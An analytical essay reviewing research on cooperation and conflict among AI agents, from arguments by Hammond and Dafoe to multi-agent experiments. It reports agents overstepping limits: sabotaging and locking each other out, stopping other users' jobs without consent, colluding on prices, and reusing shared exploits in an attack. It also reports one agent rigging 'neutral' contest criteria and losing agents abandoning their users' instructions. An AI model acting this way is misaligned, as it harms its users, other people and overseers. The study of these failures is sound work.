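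A commitment may also be credible only if no person can cancel it, which gives people a reason to remove themselves from the decision. Even when people can intervene, they may not. During the Iraq war in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

### Faithful agents with conflicting principals

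Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each AI with its own principal can't prevent conflict between principals, as with the two cars in the lane-change example. In one of their own examples, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one user, but if everyone's assistant does it, hardly anyone can book a table.

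The argument is sound, but it applies just as well to human lawyers and estate agents. To show that AI would make conflict worse, one must also show that human limits currently keep conflict in check. The restaurant example helps to show this, because few people would bother to ring every restaurant in town. Hammond and colleagues point out that many social processes work only because people are limited in number and ability. They worry, for instance, that AI assistants could destabilise banks by constantly switching their users between financial products.

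Alignment with a considerate principal would solve some of these problems. Suppose that booking every table is worth 1 to the user and causes other diners a total loss of 5. If the user cares about other people's losses with weight w, the bookings are worth 1 − 5w to the user, and a faithful assistant won't make them if w is above 1/5, so the user doesn't have to weigh other people's losses as heavily as their own. But the assistant has to know both w and how much its bookings harm other people, and a user who just asks for a nice table hasn't told it either.

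Hammond and colleagues also make the stronger claim that aligned agents with almost identical goals can produce disastrous outcomes. The ambulance experiment is a small example, since both drivers were supposed to let the ambulance through. But it shows only that such failures can happen, and Hammond and colleagues expect this kind to become rarer. The argument is more convincing when principals' interests partly conflict. If principals are bitterly opposed, their agents can do little to help, but Hammond and colleagues, like Dafoe and colleagues, think pure conflict is relatively rare.

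One AI could also act on behalf of several principals, but as with merging two agents, this leaves open how much weight to give each party.

### Whether AI agents might bargain better than people

Well-aligned agents might still settle their principals' differences better than the principals could. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems could consider more possible settlements, monitor agreements and act as mediators. In a crisis, sufficiently robust systems could absorb more information than a human leader and judge their own uncertainty better. An AI negotiator could also commit to erasing any secrets it learned, which people can't reliably do.

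Such abilities could recover some of the lost sales in the earlier example. Hammond and colleagues cite work by DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) on agents that reveal private information only if guaranteed that doing so won't leave them worse off. A buyer who values the item at 30 could offer to prove this if the seller first agrees to charge 25 once the proof checks out. The seller then gets 25 instead of nothing, and the buyer gains 5. If all buyers with values below 50 do this, the seller's best price for the rest is still 50, so every sale goes through.

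This works only if the buyer's agent can prove what the item is worth to its user, who may not know exactly. The seller's agent would also need a way to verify the proof, which is difficult because trained AI systems are hard to inspect.

People may also choose agents for their ability to win. Hammond and colleagues add that if AI systems overcome human cooperation problems, they might create more complex ones among themselves, much as adults can stop children from fighting but still have conflicts of their own.

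### When cooperation harms outsiders

Cooperation, as Dafoe and colleagues define it, can leave outsiders worse off, and they give several examples. Cryptocurrencies and the reputation systems of dark-web markets help criminals cooperate. Interest groups may work together to take wealth from the rest of society without producing anything, and a country that becomes more united can become more dangerous to its rivals. Cooperation can also undermine useful competition, as when students share answers in an exam.

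Many cooperative skills are also useful for coercion, which means getting something from others through threats or force. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, and one that can make honest messages believable may also be able to make lies believable. Knowing how to design institutions can help someone secure obedience or manipulate institutions to benefit a narrow group.

It may be hard to teach agents the good uses of these skills without the bad ones. Cooperation often relies on some coercion. A contract, for example, works partly because both sides accept that they will face punishment for breaking it. Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that competition between groups may be a valuable way to learn cooperation, but this would probably make agents better at competing and threatening too.

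### The case for spreading cooperative skill widely

Despite these dangers, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesise that large gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall, provided the gains are widely distributed, and they offer three arguments for this.

Their first argument is that cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a second-order effect, so if many people become better at cooperating, the direct benefits will plausibly outweigh the harm. But second-order effects can be larger than first-order ones. Under the demand formula from the pricing experiments, moving from the competitive price to the average price in the 2026 replication increases the firms' joint profit by about 0.20 per potential customer and costs customers about 0.27.

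Two sellers can coordinate much more easily than thousands of buyers, though customers could organise too if the gains were widely distributed. Hammond and colleagues warn of "agentic inequality", in which people with more or better agents can out-negotiate or exploit the rest.

The second argument is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess rivals who both train gain little advantage over each other. Two people who both become better at cooperating, however, can achieve more together. Dafoe and colleagues say coercive gains cancel out most when the coercion merely transfers wealth. Even then, both sides have to improve at a similar rate, and defence has to keep up with attack. Hammond and colleagues worry that cyberattacks might improve faster than defences, which could make extortion cheaper and more widespread.

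For more destructive capabilities, Dafoe and colleagues appeal to deterrence. They observe that nuclear weapons haven't led to more destruction, because leaders who possess them have been much less aggressive toward each other. This record is weak evidence that deterrence is safe, since it could easily have occurred even if the risk was serious. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year since the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 77 years to 2026 would have been 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%.

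Nuclear deterrence has relied on leaders who could hesitate. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated the country's leaders. As Hammond and colleagues note, this made the threat of retaliation more credible but left little chance to reverse a mistake. AI agents could create the same problem for many other kinds of threat. Deterrence also requires knowing whom to punish, which would be harder with large numbers of anonymous agents than with a few nuclear states.

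The third argument is that, historically, larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. Single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms and then to colonies and societies, and tribes gave way to cities, states and global trade. But a structure can be effective without improving welfare, and we learn little from the history of the survivors about the groups they conquered or displaced. Dafoe and colleagues themselves think competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions. A large, cohesive state may provide peace at home and still be a more dangerous enemy.

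Dafoe and colleagues say that much depends on who gains the skills, and they want researchers to look for skills that favour cooperation over coercion. Simple communication may be one, because an agent can ignore a channel that does it no good. Contracts that need everyone's consent may be safer than commitments that one side can make alone. Reputation systems less clearly favour cooperation. Hammond and colleagues point out that an agent could build a reputation for carrying out threats, though it would have to accept the losses from doing so and avoid punishment afterwards.

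## How AI agents behave together in experiments

Much of the evidence so far comes from theory or from simple programs such as the pricing software. Researchers now also study groups of *language-model agents*, AI systems that are built on models like GPT or Claude and can use tools and send messages. Most of these experiments put ordinary commercial models in a group and add few rules, so they test fairly directly whether capable agents cooperate when nobody has designed them to.

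### Working on a shared task

Cooperation should be easiest when agents want the same thing and don't depend on each other's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test of this kind, in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents had the same instructions and shared a forum where they could divide up the work. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The group, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws, while agents that couldn't talk to each other found 21.

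These counts make cooperation look far more efficient than it was. The group used 27 million tokens (small pieces of text that a model processes), while the independent agents used 6.5 million. The group found about 13 times as many flaws in total, but only about 3 times as many per token. The independent agents were also told to search only the core code of each project, and roughly half of the group's finds were elsewhere. Within the core code, Anthropic judges that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw. But the two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so letting the group choose where to look did turn up flaws that the independent agents missed.

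Sharing discoveries can also make agents more dangerous to outsiders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that carried out an attack using exploits that other agents had posted on a message board.

Much larger groups can work well with the right structure. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so the agents didn't have to trust each other's work.

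Agents found it harder to write software together when their code had to fit together. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. In groups of 80, agents running on the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only those running on Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, had a high acceptance rate while sharing a lot of code. All the games were bad, and giving the agents assigned roles or a "CEO" to direct them made little difference.

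Even a successful team may not be worth its cost. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents on a software-building benchmark, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the scores differed significantly in only one of the four comparisons.

Groups can also fail to use what their members know. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. All four knew the facts that favoured the wrong option, but each fact favouring the right one was known to only one agent. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on other models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

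A team may also be less careful than its members would be alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of a manager and eight programmers to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

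Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system for harm, and when they noticed a problem, they often left it alone because it was outside their assigned part. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most effective approach was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

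### One agent for each person

The agents in these earlier tests shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied the horizontal problem, in which each agent serves a different person and all draw on the same resource. They compared teams of such agents with a single coordinating agent that served everyone. They built 77 scenarios in four environments and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in each.

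The table gives results for the two Claude models in three of the environments. The team's agents could send each other messages.

| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: team | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| **Software release queue** | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
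| **Clinic calendar** | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed for different reasons, so they needed different fixes. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. When the team grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a leader improved the results at every team size, and with four or eight users, a leader told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator. In the release queue, agents roughly matched or beat the coordinator once they knew the release manager's priorities, with or without a leader.

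In the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a waiting-list place or a later date when they could have moved a routine appointment instead. Strict booking instructions raised success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 teams did better without a messaging tool than with one, perhaps because they could still share patient notes.

The personal assistants often placed the order before reading their messages. Making one agent responsible for checkout was no better than running the failed cases again. A software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed cases for Opus 5 and 62% for Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% for rerunning them without the check.

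These losses don't necessarily mean the agents lacked cooperative skill. Paliskara and colleagues scored the group's result, but each agent had instructions only from its own user. An agent that protects its user's jobs can serve that user well and still lower the group's score. Some agents raised the group's score by behaving badly. In the computing test, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher.

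Agents can do better when a trade makes both sides happier. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, told Claude briefly what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because the agents knew too little about their users' tastes. When Anthropic reran the market with other models and instructions, an agent's model affected its results more than its instructions did.

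### Three agents with incompatible orders

A harder test is whether agents can stop a conflict when they can't all follow their instructions. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to translate a program on a shared machine, each into a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. The agents had four hours per run, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, and their methods became more aggressive over time. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent shut the others out or the conflict was never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on a way to stop. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview settled within two hours, though Anthropic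 gives an exact truce rate only for Mythos 5.

The 98% figure overstates how peacefully Mythos 5 behaved. In some runs, an agent first won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic doesn't regard the Mythos models as strictly better at resolving such conflicts, because their greater skill also lets them take forceful action sooner.

A truce is not always what the agents' principals would want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which the language with the best performance would win. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, so the agents achieved horizontal coordination with each other but somewhat weakened vertical coordination with their users. In many successful truces with various models, the agents asked a human to intervene,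 which seems a better way to decide whose instructions should take priority.

### Prices and social dilemmas

Agents sometimes cooperate readily when people don't want them to. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete to sell goods, each with the same costs and the goal of maximising its own profit. When they could talk privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private messages, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list, which Anthropic also counts as collusion.

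The agreed minimum prices are strong evidence of collusion. Matching prices alone are weaker evidence, because sellers with equal costs would also charge equal prices if they competed fully. Prices well above cost would be more telling, but Anthropic gives no price levels for this version. Copies of one model may also choose the same price because they respond to the same situation in similar ways. That similarity doesn't always help them. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time.

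Public-goods games test whether agents will give something up for a group. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens of play money and could put some into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven shared one pot, each contributed token returned only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to its giver. Each agent would therefore gain by giving nothing, but all would have 32 tokens if everyone gave everything and only 20 if nobody gave.

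In each round, agents could also choose to join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. Punishing cost one token and took three from the target. An agent that kept all its tokens while the other six gave everything would gain about 15.4 tokens, but would lose 18 if each of the others spent one token on punishing it. Sanctions could therefore make cooperation worthwhile if agents were willing to spend tokens on them.

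Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional chat model, gave an average of 18.7 tokens per round, and three other chat models gave 14 to 15. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, gave 5.4. However, more reasoning may not always reduce cooperation. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised the effort setting of another reasoning model, o3-mini, from low to medium to high, its giving rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, so this trend is uncertain.

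*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games, and found little difference between those that reason at length and those that don't. In single rounds, all of them nearly always defected except the oldest, GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. However, the experimenters had told every model to maximise its own points, which in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting. The models were therefore following instructions, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do for a considerate user.

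Tewolde and colleagues also tested the same selfish models with mechanisms meant to make cooperation in their interest. They scaled the results so that 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a record of past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Same partner each round | 59% |
| A mediator that can play for those who delegate to it | 70% |
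| Contracts that attach payments to actions | 80% |

Contracts work by changing the payoffs. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 3, and the other gets 0. Suppose the players agree that a lone defector must pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator is now worth 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector is worth 2 instead of 0. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

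The agents wrote and voted on the contracts and mediators themselves, and newer models made much better use of them. With mediators, both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored above 85%, while GPT-4o scored 24%. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common. This selection favoured cooperation when the agents had contracts, mediators or repeated partners, raising the score to about 99% or more. Without any such arrangement, the score fell to 2%.

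People have also tried to build more cooperative agents directly. The Concordia Contest, which the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored in 2024, tested agents with unfamiliar partners in text-based situations such as haggling, organising a strike or forming an alliance between villages. Twenty-five teams submitted agents that all used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so they competed only on the code around it. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that the average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent".

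The contest agents struggled with several skills, including persuasion and discouraging antisocial behaviour. But Gemma 2 was a small model even then. Several contestants also said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so Smith and colleagues warn that the low scores may partly reflect overfitting, meaning that people had tuned their agents too closely to those scenarios.

### Whether general progress is enough

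Anthropic concludes from its experiments that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from greater intelligence or from aligning agents individually. The best support for this is probably Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment with sepsis teams. All the models had been through alignment training, yet the most capable one showed the largest gap between team and single agent. But the same model had the smallest gap on another task in the study, so there is no clear trend with capability.

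Newer models improved in other tests without any added leader or contract. Mythos 5 reached far more truces than the older models and was much better at pooling information. Newer models were also better at identifying which informant was lying. If such gains continue, ordinary progress might produce a good deal of cooperation before anyone designs it.

It is hard to tell what caused these gains, because each new model differs from the last in several ways. It may have more general ability, different alignment training and more practice working in groups. Anthropic suspects that agents reach a truce when they consider how others see the situation and are willing to stop and defer to a human. Considering how others see things sounds more like general ability, and being willing to defer sounds more like alignment. To separate the two effects, a developer could train versions of one model that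 differ only in alignment training, then give each version the same conflicting orders. If alignment training turned out to be responsible, people would still have built the cooperation deliberately, though not through research on cooperation.

Comparisons between models also depend on how one measures the gap. In the computing test, the stronger model, Opus 5, seems to have cooperated worse than Sonnet 5 if one counts the percentage points lost by working as a team (34 against 20), but better if one measures the team's score as a share of its coordinator's (47% against 38%).

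The gains from these fixes show that design can help, but it is also unclear how much of the help came from better coordination. The clinic agents received better instructions about booking as well as about sharing information. The coordinator they overtook didn't have those instructions and might have improved just as much with them. In the computing test, the leaders had an explicit goal for the whole group, which the other agents lacked. Having a leader helped with the computing budget but not with group meals or the fantasy game, so no single structure seems to work everywhere.

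The results with contracts suggest that more capable models and deliberate design work best together. More capable models used contracts and mediators better, but still defected when they had neither. The contest agents were built with plenty of deliberate design but ran on a weak model, and most did no better than the baseline. This makes it less likely that either capability or design would be enough alone, at least where agents pursue only their own interests.

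Most of the experiments also used copies of a single model. Three copies of Mythos 5 may reach a truce easily because each can predict how the others will act. Tewolde and colleagues paired different models, but in simple games. A truce among agents from rival companies would be better evidence of general cooperative skill.

The experiments also lack a human baseline. Anthropic compared AI agents only with other AI agents, as did Paliskara and colleagues, and the contest's baseline was also a program. A coordinator that knows everyone's requests has an advantage over any team of separate representatives, human or machine. Human groups are also known to overlook facts that only one member knows, and bystanders often leave a problem to someone else.

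*Corrupted by Reasoning* takes its human figures from an experiment published in 2006. People in that study gave 18.3 tokens on average, about the same as Llama-3.3-70B. They punished more often than they rewarded, whereas all the language models did the opposite. The comparison is rough because some of the human figures cover only the final rounds, while the models' figures cover the whole game.

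The lack of a human baseline matters most for the conflict over the shared program. Three human programmers with the same incompatible orders might quickly talk to each other and ask their managers what to do, in which case replacing them with agents would create a new danger. But if they would also lock each other out, the experiment mostly shows what happens when people give incompatible orders.
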